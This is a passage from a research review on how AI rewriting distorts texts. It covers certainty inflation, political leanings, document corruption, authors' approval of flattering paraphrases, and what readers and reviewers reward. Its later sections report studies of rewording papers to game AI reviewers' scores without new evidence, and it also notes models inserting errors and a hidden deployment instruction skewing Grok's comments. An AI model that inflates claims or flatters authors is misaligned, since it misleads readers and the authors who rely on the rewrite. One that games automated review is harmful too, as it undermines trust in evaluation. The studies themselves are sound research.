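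The models still changed the positions the posts expressed. Gemma 3 12B, for example, shifted posts against atheism and in favour of every other topic in the main set, including feminism and legal abortion. Other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the shifts were not always significant. A model that flatters its users should make opponents of feminism sound more opposed and supporters sound more supportive. Because the sample had equal numbers from both sides, an average shift in one direction is better evidence of a leaning than of flattery.

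It is less clear that the leaning is political. When the researchers asked the models for their own statements on each topic, the opinions in them correlated with the shifts at 0.41, which accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation. The models' statements favoured atheism, but their edits shifted posts against it. The main set also included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and few partisans would favour both.

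Part of the shift may come from tone. The classifiers score a post by how closely it resembles human posts for and against the topic. If opponents' posts are ruder, a model that only makes the language more polite will make a post score as more favourable. That could also explain the exception for atheism, if the religious posts were warmer than the atheist ones. However, in *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 made arguments less positive more often than more positive. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that giving a model a conservative viewpoint weakened or even reversed its shift in favour of abortion, so an opinion can affect the edits.

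Some of a model's leanings come from the company that deploys it. Researchers reproduced a feature on X that has Grok add context to other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. The difference was no longer significant when they removed X's instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. Grok was commenting on the posts, not paraphrasing them, but a hidden instruction could affect a writing assistant in the same way.

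To estimate how small shifts might add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of a social network. In its simplest form, an AI rewrite turns an opinion *x* into

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*,

where *ν* is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post, and *m*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the author's own position that survives. If *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8, a post at 0.4 comes out at 0.44.

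People then read one another's rewritten posts and adjust their views, but each keeps a weight *λ* on their initial opinion. When everyone has the same *λ* and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in average opinion equals the average one-off shift multiplied by

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

With *m* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.3, this is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. For less stubborn people, with *λ* = 0.1, it is about 4.7. The shift is amplified because people absorb the shifted opinions, write new posts from them and have the AI shift those as well. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60 per cent of whom used the AI, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. No real person's opinion changed in these simulations, so they show what could happen if people respond to posts in this way. They suggest that a bias too small for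 any one author to notice could still matter when many authors share it.

### Plain corruption

Other changes seem to serve no opinion or style. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, using pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. After ten such pairs, a program written for that type of document measured how much of the content had survived.

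Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 81 per cent of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73 per cent and GPT-5.4 72 per cent. The average across all 19 models was about half. Weaker models lost content mostly by deleting it, and the best models mostly by introducing errors, which are harder for an author to spot.

A model would return a document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the total loss. Certainty inflation, by contrast, consists of many small changes that mostly go the same way, like the "could be" that became "may be" and then "are" in the X-ray reports. Belem and colleagues also reran their tests with the models always choosing the most likely next word, and concluded that random word choice did not cause the distortion. Ordinary error is therefore a poor explanation for the shift towards certainty,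 though it explains Claude's muddled sentence about drawbacks and benefits well.

Laban and colleagues' results are not an error rate for paraphrasing, because splitting and merging accounts is harder than rewording a paragraph. Even on these tasks, the three best models preserved 94 to 97 per cent of the content after one round trip. Models are also improving quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is 16 months older than GPT-5.4, preserved only 15 per cent after 20 edits. But an expert who puts a long report through many rounds of restructuring should check the figures as well as the hedges.

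### Why findings gain certainty and opinions lose it

Most of the models that Belem and colleagues tested increased the stated certainty of scientific findings more often than they reduced it, while GPT-5 mini made some students' opinions more cautious. If flattery were the main cause, the paraphrases should have made both scientists and students sound more certain. A model's views on particular topics also would not explain a shift toward certainty across hundreds of unrelated findings.

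A common style can explain both results if models write confidently about science and even-handedly about matters of opinion. But anyone can invent a style to fit each result after seeing it, so this explanation needs a way to identify the style in advance.

Repeated rewriting can change a text in ways that do not favour its author. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models rewrote one another's texts in long chains. Positivity, toxicity and difficulty each moved towards a stable level, which Perez and colleagues estimated by regression from the texts' initial and final scores.

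Tsirtsis and colleagues' formula could also be applied to certainty, taking *x* as how certain a claim sounds. Suppose a regression on rewritten findings gave *f*(*x*) = 0.6*x* + 0.32. The stable level, which rewriting leaves unchanged, would be 0.32/(1 − 0.6) = 0.8. A hedged claim at 0.4 would rise to 0.56, while a confident one at 0.9 would fall only to 0.86. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that Belem and colleagues found, in which most models strengthened hedged findings more often than they weakened confident ones. A common style that is more confident than most of the original sentences could produce this pattern without any flattery. A real analysis would have to allow for measurement error, because a claim that a judge wrongly scores as very hedged will tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed.

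Flattery would make the stable level higher for the user's findings than for a stranger's. If a model pulls a stranger's findings towards 0.8 and the user's own towards 0.9, the extra 0.1 is favouritism. Admitted weaknesses would be a second check, since a confident style would state them more strongly and flattery would play them down. None of these studies sorted sentences by whose work they described or by whether they admitted a weakness. Their results suggest that a common style explains most of what models do to a text better than flattery does, but they don't rule out some flattery as well.

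## Experiments with people whose own writing was rewritten

The 86 students whose essays GPT-5 mini and the other models revised never saw the revisions, so they could not object to them. In other experiments, people did compare an AI version with their own writing, but most of them were members of the public writing about politics or personal matters. A few researchers have judged AI versions of their own papers, but no published experiment seems to have given experts a blind choice between a faithful paraphrase of their work and an embellished one. The argument that experts prefer embellishment therefore relies on studies of other people and other tasks.

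### Most writers chose the AI version

Röttger and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, their main study, in June and July 2025. Each of the 1,501 writers responded to three political propositions, such as one that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, with the input chosen at random.

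The writers then had to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and most of their edits were minor. For explaining their view to someone, they preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases and their own paragraph in 16 per cent, and they had no preference in the remaining 21 per cent.

The writers' choice of the AI version is better evidence that they approved of it than their lack of editing is. Editing takes effort, and people paid a fixed fee for an online task have little reason to do it. Choosing the AI version saved the writers no effort, because they had already finished their own paragraphs.

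About half the time, writers who preferred the AI version said that it reflected their opinion better, but that answer is hard to interpret. Writers preferred the AI version more than half the time in every condition, including the one where the model had only their numerical rating. A rating of 80 out of 100 for agreement with mandatory vaccination doesn't include the writer's reasons, so the model has to supply them. It may have produced common arguments that the writers already held, or the writers may have read good arguments for their side and adopted them.

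### How readers saw the writers

Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI might have written some of them. About ten people read each paragraph and answered 29 questions about the text and its writer. Perceived distortion is the difference between readers' impressions of a writer from the writer's own paragraph and from the AI version, including any edits the writer made to it. The main results exclude cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since they probably would not have sent the AI version to anyone.

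| Readers' impression | Change with AI (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were more privileged when AI had rewritten their text. The odds that a reader put a writer in a higher band were 5.3 times as high for education and 4.4 times as high for income, and the odds of taking the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. Sounding like a native speaker could help the many scientists who write in a second language, and a model can produce this effect without changing any claim.

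The writers who had seemed least confident changed most. Those at the 10th percentile gained 18.3 points, and those at the 90th gained 2.6. Part of this gap is probably a statistical artefact. With only ten readers per paragraph, some paragraphs score lowest through bad luck, and a second paragraph from the same writer would tend to score higher even if no model had been involved. But the same effect should have lowered the most confident writers' scores, and they still rose a little. This fits the idea that models pull texts towards a common style, which seems more confident than what nine out of ten of these writers produced unaided.

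All these figures mix cases in which the model rewrote a full paragraph with cases in which it composed one from a number or a few notes. Only the full-paragraph cases resemble paraphrasing. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored on a 100-point scale, the average size of the shift depended heavily on what the model received:

| What the model received | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| The rating only | 10.5 |
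| The bullet points | 10.2 |
| The paragraph, with a request to "improve" it | 6.0 |
| The paragraph, with a request to "rewrite" it | 4.8 |

A plain rewrite shifted readers' impressions by less than half as much as a paragraph composed from a rating. The average shift over all conditions was about 8.7 points. If the effect on confidence shrank in proportion, a plain rewrite would make a writer seem about 4 points more confident, not 7.8. This is a rough guess, because a model given the whole paragraph may have less room to add information than to add confidence. The plain rewrite still shifted impressions, even though the model had the writer's complete text and wasn't told to improve it.

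### Which changes writers say they would accept

Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers how they would feel about AI changing the impression they made. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, writers gave an average of 81 to seeming clearer, 73 to seeming more informative and 72 to seeming more relevant. They also accepted seeming more confident. They gave 35 to seeming more extreme, and generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their opinions, emotions or background.

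The changes that writers found most acceptable also tended to be the largest (the correlation was 0.68). One would expect this if developers had trained the models on what users like, but it doesn't show that they did. It also suggests that writers' objections won't do much to stop paraphrases from making claims more certain. Removing "may" and "perhaps" is an easy way to make writing seem confident, though seeming confident is not quite the same as making a more certain claim.

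Readers who thought a writer was confident also tended to think the writer was extreme, with a correlation of 0.60, so writers can't easily appear confident without also appearing extreme. Most of the writers had said they didn't want to look more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that had this effect. In a follow-up study, a warning about the effect changed neither how often writers edited nor what they chose.

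Calling this hypocrisy would be harsh, because a writer looking at one AI version has almost no way of seeing a shift of 4.5 points. That figure is an average over thousands of paragraphs, and different readers of a single paragraph disagree by far more. An expert looking at one abstract has the same problem, but can at least look for particular words.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026 the researchers tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In the trust study, 802 new readers played a game with real money. Each round, they read a paragraph, supposedly by another participant, and decided how much of 20p to give its author. They understood that the author would receive three times that amount and could return any portion of it, so giving more showed more trust. On average, readers gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was the AI version.

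In the persuasion study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposition on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about it. The AI versions moved their ratings 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human versions did.

Röttger and colleagues selected 200 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI version gave a very different impression of the writer and 200 in which it gave a similar one. Among the similar pairs, the AI version had an advantage of only 0.58 points in trust and no significant advantage in persuasion. Among the very different pairs, its advantage was 2.49 points in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. They conclude that the effects come from distortion, not from AI assistance as such.

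The way they selected the pairs allows another explanation. In the main study, the gap between the two versions was largest where the writer's own paragraph was weakest, so the very different pairs probably contain the worst human paragraphs. A competent AI paragraph would score higher than a poor human one on trust and persuasion even if it represented the writer perfectly. Comparing only the AI paragraphs from the two groups would help distinguish the two explanations.

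Either way, members of the public trusted the writers more and moved further towards their views. But the models had written all these paragraphs from bullet points, and the selection left out every pair in which the writer had preferred their own version, so the figures don't show how much a writer gains from a paraphrase. Giving a stranger a few pence also has little in common with a referee trusting a result.

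### Satisfied with a text that isn't quite one's own

Writers can notice that a text no longer sounds like them and still be content with it. In the user trial from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves, and some refused to let the model write anything. The other 27 had the model generate much of the text.

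These heavy users rated their essays as much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did. The reported statistics imply a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative, by about half a standard deviation, yet they were not significantly less satisfied with them. They didn't report finding the writing significantly easier, so reduced effort doesn't obviously explain their satisfaction.

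The trial can't show that heavy use caused these results, because participants chose how much to use the model. People who care less about sounding like themselves may be more willing to let a model write their essay, and happier with the result. With only 27 heavy users, the trial could also have missed a modest drop in satisfaction. Participants were also composing an essay with a chatbot, not checking a rewrite of a finished piece.

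Editing an AI draft makes it sound more like the person, but less than people think. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people on tasks for which they considered their personal style important, such as wedding vows and apology letters. The participants did some tasks alone, and for others they listed the details they wanted to include, received a draft from the model o4-mini, and had at least two minutes to edit it until it sounded like them.

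The researchers compared the texts with an embedding model trained to recognise authors by their style. Editing moved the drafts away from the language model's style and towards the participants' unaided writing, but they remained much closer to the language model's. The edited texts also resembled other people's edited texts more than they resembled what the same person had written alone. But on average, the participants rated their edited and unaided texts as almost equally representative of their own style.

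Baumler and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. The participants may have overlooked traces of the model's style, perhaps because they were looking for well-known signs such as the word "delve". Or the embedding model may measure features that people don't consider part of their style. The design also exaggerates the gap somewhat, because participants did different tasks with and without AI, and people write differently for different tasks, such as a eulogy and an apology.

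Participants' edits show that people don't always keep the grander version. Where a draft had praised someone's "amazing spirit" and boundless generosity, one participant wrote only that he was "an amazing man", though other participants put in clichés of their own. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31 per cent of the drafts, so they were reading with some care. A scientist might likewise correct a wrong sample size in a paraphrase but leave in a change from "suggests" to "shows".

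### Why authors may be poor judges

People tend to see themselves in a flattering light, a bias psychologists call self-enhancement. In 2008 Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch published an experiment on faces that comes close to the question of paraphrase. Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?* describes how they photographed students and, two to four weeks later, asked them to pick out their real face from eleven images. The other images blended the student's face, to varying degrees, with either a very attractive composite face or the faces of people with a disorder affecting the skull and face. According to *Magic cosmetic fillers*, a later paper on recognising one's own face, the experiment found that people were more likely to recognise a more attractive version as their own.

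The students were trying to identify an accurate picture, not choose a flattering portrait. Epley and Whitchurch also found the bias when people identified a friend's face, but not when they identified the face of someone they barely knew. If the same holds for writing, an expert could read an embellished paraphrase and sincerely believe it was what she had said. A co-author or a friendly colleague might make the same mistake, so a stranger would be a better checker.

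The analogy is limited because faces have nothing equivalent to a hedge, and because the students had to rely on memory, whereas an author can compare the paraphrase with the original. The bias should matter most when the author doesn't make that comparison, which is probably common when a rewrite reads well and seems familiar.

The psychologist William Swann argued for a rival to self-enhancement called self-verification, in which people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when that isn't flattering. In experiments that Swann and colleagues published in 1992, people with a low opinion of themselves tended to choose the company of someone who had judged them unfavourably over someone who had judged them well. By this account, a statistician who prides herself on caution would dislike a paraphrase that says "proves", because it makes her sound less cautious than she believes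 she is.

The two motives lead to different predictions only when an author's self-image is modest. An author who already believes her study was a breakthrough will want a paraphrase to call it one under either motive. The answers that Röttger and colleagues collected seem to reflect both motives, since writers welcomed changes that made them seem more capable but resisted changes to their opinions and identity. Experts may welcome a more certain paraphrase if they see certainty as a sign of competence, but object if they see it as part of their opinion.

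Under a well-known rule for fair argument, the person whose position is restated judges the restatement. In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Dennett advised critics to restate an opponent's position, before attacking it, so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." Dennett credited the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport.

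The rule works well for critics because they are tempted to weaken the position, and its owner will notice and complain. It protects much less against someone who is tempted to strengthen it. The nap researcher would surely reject a paraphrase that said her study had found nothing, but she might thank a model for using the word "establishes". If she wishes she had put it that way, the paraphrase differs from what she wrote. Her approval shows that it doesn't understate her claim, but is little evidence of whether it overstates it.

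### Recognising what one meant

An author may still be right to prefer the changed version. For example, a researcher who ran a randomised trial might have written "correlated with" out of habit when "caused" was more accurate.

In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers answered questions about themselves, such as how confident they were in their opinions, and readers later answered the same questions about the writers. The readers' estimates were further from the writers' own answers for the AI versions than for the originals. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI versions conveyed the writers better than their own words had.

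That is evidence against the idea that the AI versions generally revealed what the writers had meant, though it doesn't refute it for every writer. Readers found the AI versions far more informative, so they might have misjudged a writer's confidence and still understood her reasons better. The writers' answers about themselves could also be wrong. But a writer's own statement of how sure she is seems a fair standard for judging certainty, and the AI versions did worse by that kind of standard. Certainty is also the commitment that models most often change in scientific text.

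A rewrite can sometimes recover what an author meant. Milton Pividori and Casey Greene built a tool that uses a language model to revise scientific manuscripts. In a preprint, *A publishing infrastructure for AI-assisted academic authoring*, they report that the model corrected a wrong reference to a symbol in one of their equations, an error they had overlooked. The equation itself showed which symbol was right. But when a model changes "may reduce" to "reduces", the manuscript rarely shows which one the author meant, unless it includes her statistics.

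### Researchers who judged AI versions of their own papers

The few studies that asked researchers about their own work mostly asked whether the AI version was accurate. In *TLDR*, Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020) emailed computer science researchers and had them score one-sentence summaries that two early language models had written of their papers. A score of 1 meant false or misleading, 2 meant partially accurate and 3 meant mostly correct. Twenty-nine researchers scored summaries of 64 papers, and both models averaged 2.5.

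In *Generative AI as a Tool for Environmental Health Research Translation* (2023), Anderson, Kanneganti and colleagues had authors rate ChatGPT's summaries of their own environmental health papers, without telling them that AI was involved. Across five papers, the average rating was 3.9 out of 5. The authors rated ChatGPT's answers about the most important finding highest, at 4.1 on average, and a general 500-word summary lowest, at 3.4.

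The summaries contained errors. One linked measures of wellbeing to cardiovascular disease, whereas the study had linked them to the risk of the disease. Another mentioned questions about pollution and greenery around the home that weren't in the study. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an author is a suitable judge of accuracy but perhaps not of other qualities.

Neither study showed authors a second version that made stronger or weaker claims. A rating of 4 out of 5 could therefore mean that the author noticed an exaggeration and forgave it, that the author liked the exaggeration, or that the summary didn't exaggerate.

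*TLDR* contains better evidence about authors' tastes, from a comparison of summaries written by people. Researchers who submit papers to some conferences write their own one-sentence summary. Cachola and colleagues compared these with summaries that trained students had derived from peer reviews of the same papers, using the opening of each review, where reviewers usually describe the work. In a sample of 76 papers, 18 of the authors' summaries (23.7 per cent) claimed some value for the work, with phrases like "novel" or "state-of-the-art", compared with 6 of the reviewer-based summaries (7.9 per cent).

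The students were told to leave out criticism and excess detail, and some may have treated praise as excess. The authors were also trying to get a paper accepted. Still, authors seem to think a good summary of their work should mention its merits about three times as often as reviewers do. A paraphrase that mentions merits adds something many authors would have written themselves, and they might find a faithful paraphrase of a plainer sentence incomplete.

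Authors catch more when they go through a rewrite line by line. In *A publishing infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-assisted academic authoring*, Pividori and Greene (2024) had a GPT-3 model revise three of their own manuscripts. They compared every change with the original to check whether the revision preserved the meaning and important details, and whether it introduced anything false. They judged most revisions good, but found that some removed important details and occasionally changed what a sentence meant.

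In the worst case, the model replaced a paragraph about a gene-editing screen with a description of an experiment that never happened. Pividori and Greene suspect that it generated the paragraph from the manuscript's title and keywords, which were in every prompt. Any author would notice such an error. Pividori and Greene were also judging their own tool and knew which text the model had written, and they acknowledge in the preprint that their evaluation was subjective. They don't report how many hedges changed. The model is also long obsolete, so the study is more useful for showing how to check a rewrite than for predicting what one will contain.

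The European Society of Cardiology (2025) describes a study in which Philip Moons and colleagues used Google's NotebookLM to make podcasts about ten papers from a cardiovascular nursing journal. They sent each podcast to the paper's author without saying that AI had made it. Most of the authors found the podcasts reliable, and half were surprised to learn that they were AI-generated. But some objected that the hosts had hyped their findings with words such as "amazing" and "groundbreaking".

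These authors complained about the compliment instead of enjoying it, as self-verification would predict. They also noticed factual problems. According to Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication*, one podcast confused the management of heart failure with its diagnosis.

The study is small, and the European Society of Cardiology doesn't say how many of the ten objected. Embellishments like "groundbreaking" are also the easiest to notice, and this one came from two chatty, unfamiliar podcast voices whose American accents some of the authors found jarring. An author who objects to "groundbreaking" in a podcast may not notice when "is associated with" becomes "increases" in her own abstract. In the Cardiff group's survey, many scientists recognised that a press release had exaggerated their work, which suggests that scientists don't always correct the exaggerations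 they notice.

### From crowd workers to experts

Röttger and colleagues found that people who had just written out their own view, and had every opportunity to correct the AI version, usually approved a text that gave readers a different impression of them. Models from three companies all shifted impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. The finding about approval probably does apply to experts, so an expert's approval of an AI paraphrase is unlikely to guarantee that it is faithful.

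The experiment doesn't show how often experts would approve an embellished paraphrase. The writers were giving opinions on propositions that a computer had picked for them, and their median rating of their own knowledge of the issue was 56 out of 100. The results held when the researchers excluded people who reported little knowledge, interest or confidence, but even a well-informed citizen differs from a scientist describing her own data. A trial result has a measured uncertainty, which an opinion on vaccination policy lacks, so a researcher who sounds surer than she feels about the result misreports it, and a referee may notice.

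Experts' writing also has less room for improvement. The weakest writers gained most from AI, and people who publish for a living probably write better than the average crowd worker, at least in their first language. Experts may also edit AI text more. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants generally made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, but those with doctorates made more. The abstracts weren't their own, so this shows that they were willing to edit AI text, but not that they can tell when it flatters them.

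Other differences could make experts worse judges of paraphrases of their own work. An expert may have spent years producing and defending a finding, and a grant or promotion may depend on it, whereas a crowd worker has little at stake in a paragraph about a random proposition. If people mistake a more attractive version of their own face for the real one, a scientist may well mistake a flattering paraphrase of her finding for an accurate one.

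A direct test would not be hard to run. *GoodPoint* (2026) had 13 authors rate AI feedback on their own papers, so researchers will take part in this sort of study. But a direct test would need many more participants. If experts chose an inflated paraphrase over an equally polished faithful one 60 per cent of the time, the test would need about 200 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference. The studies of AI summaries, revisions and podcasts involved fewer than 50 researchers in total.

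Epley and Whitchurch's line-up would make a good design. A few weeks after a researcher submits a paper, an experimenter could show her several versions of its main claim, from heavily hedged to heavily inflated, and ask which one she wrote. The experimenter would then ask her to pick out the original version of a claim from a stranger's paper, which she had read around the time she submitted her own. If she picks inflated versions of both, she remembers findings in general as firmer than they were. If she picks an inflated version only of her own claim, she is a poor judge of whether a paraphrase flatters her.

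## What readers and reviewers reward

An author who can tell that a paraphrase inflates her claim might still choose it if other people liked it better. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, members of the public trusted writers slightly more, and moved slightly further towards their opinions, after reading the AI versions of those opinions. But experts write mostly for colleagues and referees, who might reward or punish a bold claim.

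### Readers choosing between abstracts

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to pick their favourite of three abstracts of the same paper. Each reader did this for three papers. One abstract was the original, written by the paper's authors before ChatGPT's release. The small model Llama 3.1 8B produced the other two, one by editing the original and one by summarising the full text. Readers chose the edited abstract 45 per cent of the time and each of the others 27 or 28 per cent.

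This preference came from the readers who knew which abstract was which. They chose the edited version 55 per cent of the time. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. The reported figures imply that they chose the edited version about 34 per cent of the time, roughly what picking at random would give. They also couldn't tell the three kinds of abstract apart better than chance.

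The readers may have liked the idea of a person writing an abstract and a machine tidying it up. Akpinar and colleagues suggest instead that readers who didn't know the source looked for signs of AI, such as robotic phrasing, while those who knew it paid more attention to the content. If so, the labelled choices are the better guide to quality. But readers usually see AI-edited abstracts without a label, and the study found no sign that they prefer them under those conditions. With only 98 unlabelled choices, the study could have missed a modest preference.

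The researchers didn't measure whether the edited abstracts made stronger claims than the originals, so we can't tell whether embellishment attracted or repelled readers. The most common theme in readers' comments on each kind of abstract was a lack of concrete results, which suggests they wanted more of them. A model can faithfully fix this by adding a number from the paper to the abstract, which makes the work look stronger without adding a claim the authors didn't make.

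### Reviewers judging edited abstracts

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports a trial in which 297 people, four-fifths of them students, edited abstracts of other people's recent computer science papers for an imaginary conference. Some participants received the published abstracts and others received versions by GPT-4o. About half of each group knew which kind they had. Each participant earned $15, plus another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of that participant's edited abstracts, chosen at random.

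Participants who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters on average, or roughly ten words, in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. Those with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Participants also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, compared with 68) and were more confident that reviewers would accept the result. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the difference in confidence fell by almost half and was no longer significant. This suggests people trusted the AI text because it read smoothly, not because it made bolder claims, though dropping a hedge can also make a sentence smoother.

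The reviewers' decisions did not depend on who had written the starting text. They accepted between 71 and 77 per cent of the abstracts in each of the four groups, and chance could explain the differences.

The reviewers, most of them graduate students, saw each edited abstract beside the published one and rated how well the edited version did justice to the research. A rating of 50 out of 100 meant the two were equally good, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as an acceptance. Taken literally, the ratings mean that reviewers preferred most of the edited abstracts to the published ones, but some reviewers may have given high ratings to abstracts they found merely adequate.

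Seeing the two versions side by side should have helped participants notice an inflated claim. A real referee has no earlier version to compare, so the trial may overstate how well reviewers would resist embellishment. The trial also didn't record whether the accepted abstracts claimed more than the originals.

### What moves an AI reviewer

Some reviewers are now language models. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Detection is imperfect, but AI reviews are clearly common enough to matter to authors. They are easier to study than human reviews because a model can score dozens of versions of the same paper with no memory of the previous ones.

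Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, did this with more than 500 recent preprints. Their program could rewrite the abstract, introduction and discussion, but not the data, figures, equations or numerical results. After each round, it used the AI reviews to plan changes, and kept them only if the reviews improved. After at most eight rounds, scores had risen by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three AI reviewers, and about three quarters of the papers had gained at least one point.

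Repositioning a paper against earlier research worked better than polishing its sentences. The program kept 49 per cent of the rounds in which it did the first, but only 28 per cent of those in which it did the second. Some of the successful changes were plainly embellishments. An AI reviewer had complained that one paper used only two datasets. The rewrite called them "complementary data regimes", and the next review listed this as a strength. The paper's score rose from 3 to 6 with no new evidence.

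This kind of search is very different from asking a chatbot to tidy a draft. The closest equivalent in the experiment, a single rewrite of the whole paper after one round of feedback, raised scores by only 0.25 to 0.33 points. When a paper had real gaps in its experiments, the gains from rewording levelled off at a score of about 5 to 5.5, below the 6 that counts as a weak acceptance.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of rewording matter by changing one feature at a time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR submissions in full, making two opposite versions for each of six features. Five AI reviewers then scored every version out of 10. The table shows the average change from the original paper's score.

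| Feature | One direction | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty claims | more assertive: +0.19 | more cautious: −0.35 |
| Reported evidence | emphasised: +0.29 | played down: −0.30 |
| Scope | broader: +0.14 | narrower: −0.29 |
| Contributions | signposted: +0.19 | woven into the text: +0.05 |
| Technical style | more formal: +0.14 | plainer: +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | more sophisticated: +0.02 | simpler: +0.01 |

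The gap between the two versions is more informative than either figure alone. Low initial scores tended to rise after a rewrite and high ones tended to fall, even when the rewrite weakened the paper's claims, as one would expect if the scores were noisy. Comparing two rewrites of the same paper removes this effect, since both start from the same initial score.

Vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference to the reviewers' scores. The largest gaps came from novelty, evidence and scope, which are much closer to the claims an author commits to. For novelty and scope, the reviewers penalised caution more than they rewarded boldness. An assertive account of a paper's novelty was 12 percentage points more likely to score at least 6 than a cautious one. Li, Wang and colleagues also used a stricter prompt to instruct the reviewers not to reward presentation for its own sake. This lowered scores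 by 1.36 points on average but did not narrow the three gaps.

An author can't count on such gains, because they depend on the models involved. When the two models strengthened all six features at once, Opus 4.8's versions gained 0.38 points on average and GPT-5.5's gained 0.03. It is also unclear how many of the assertive versions overclaimed. The models were prompted to strengthen only claims that the paper supported, but the automatic checks covered structural features such as citations and equations, not the meaning of each sentence.

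### Faithful rewriting against overclaiming

Li, Zhang and colleagues separated the two more directly, using 80 rejected conference papers. They changed only the abstracts, using three methods. One reworded the abstract while trying to keep its meaning. Another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper and was meant to stay faithful to the paper. The third deliberately exaggerated the paper's contributions. In most cases, a program tried about 20 versions with each method and kept the one an AI reviewer scored highest.

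All three methods could raise scores, and the new abstracts did so most often. Overclaiming was not the best method with either AI reviewer, though the differences were small for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers took the best result from the three methods, about 38 per cent of papers had a statistically significant increase, compared with at most about 15 per cent expected by chance. The average increases of 1.31 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.4 Mini include only the successes, so a typical paper gained less.

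This seems to show that an author gains nothing by overclaiming, but some of the "faithful" versions may not have been faithful. A language model checked whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning, and Kaliutau found that models often approve a reworded passage in which "often" has become "always". The program also kept whichever version scored highest, so if AI reviewers give hedged abstracts lower scores, it would tend to select versions in which the checker had missed a deleted "may". The new abstracts, by contrast, were based on a summary, and language models often broaden a study's findings when they summarize it. Measuring how certain the winning and losing versions sound would show how much these problems matter.

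Clearer writing might explain some of the gains. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue against this because the new abstracts were slightly less fluent than the originals. However, they measured fluency by how well an older language model could predict the text, and a new abstract might explain the paper better even if it is less predictable.

AI reviewers may reward a confident account of what a paper contains, which would explain the results of both experiments. Emphasising the reported evidence raised scores in one experiment, and writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper raised them in the other. Exaggerating beyond the paper may have added little because the reviewers also had the full text. If reviewers do reward confidence, a cautious author would still be at a disadvantage.

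A model that sees only the title and abstract has much less to check. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles that universities submitted to the UK's national research assessment in 2021. About 17.5 per cent of the abstracts contained one of 282 phrases that signal novelty, such as "a novel approach". ChatGPT scored these abstracts 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale. In health and life sciences, those with such phrases scored 0.12 points higher for originality but no higher for rigour.

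One innocent explanation is that researchers who have found something new are more likely to say so. Kousha and Thelwall tried to allow for this by comparing ChatGPT's rankings with expert scores. Because the assessment's scores for individual articles had been deleted, they used departmental averages. In 33 of 34 subject areas, ChatGPT ranked abstracts with novelty phrases higher than their departments' averages would suggest. But a department's average is weak evidence of whether a particular article is original, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT was rewarding new ideas or novelty phrases.

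### Promotional language since chatbots

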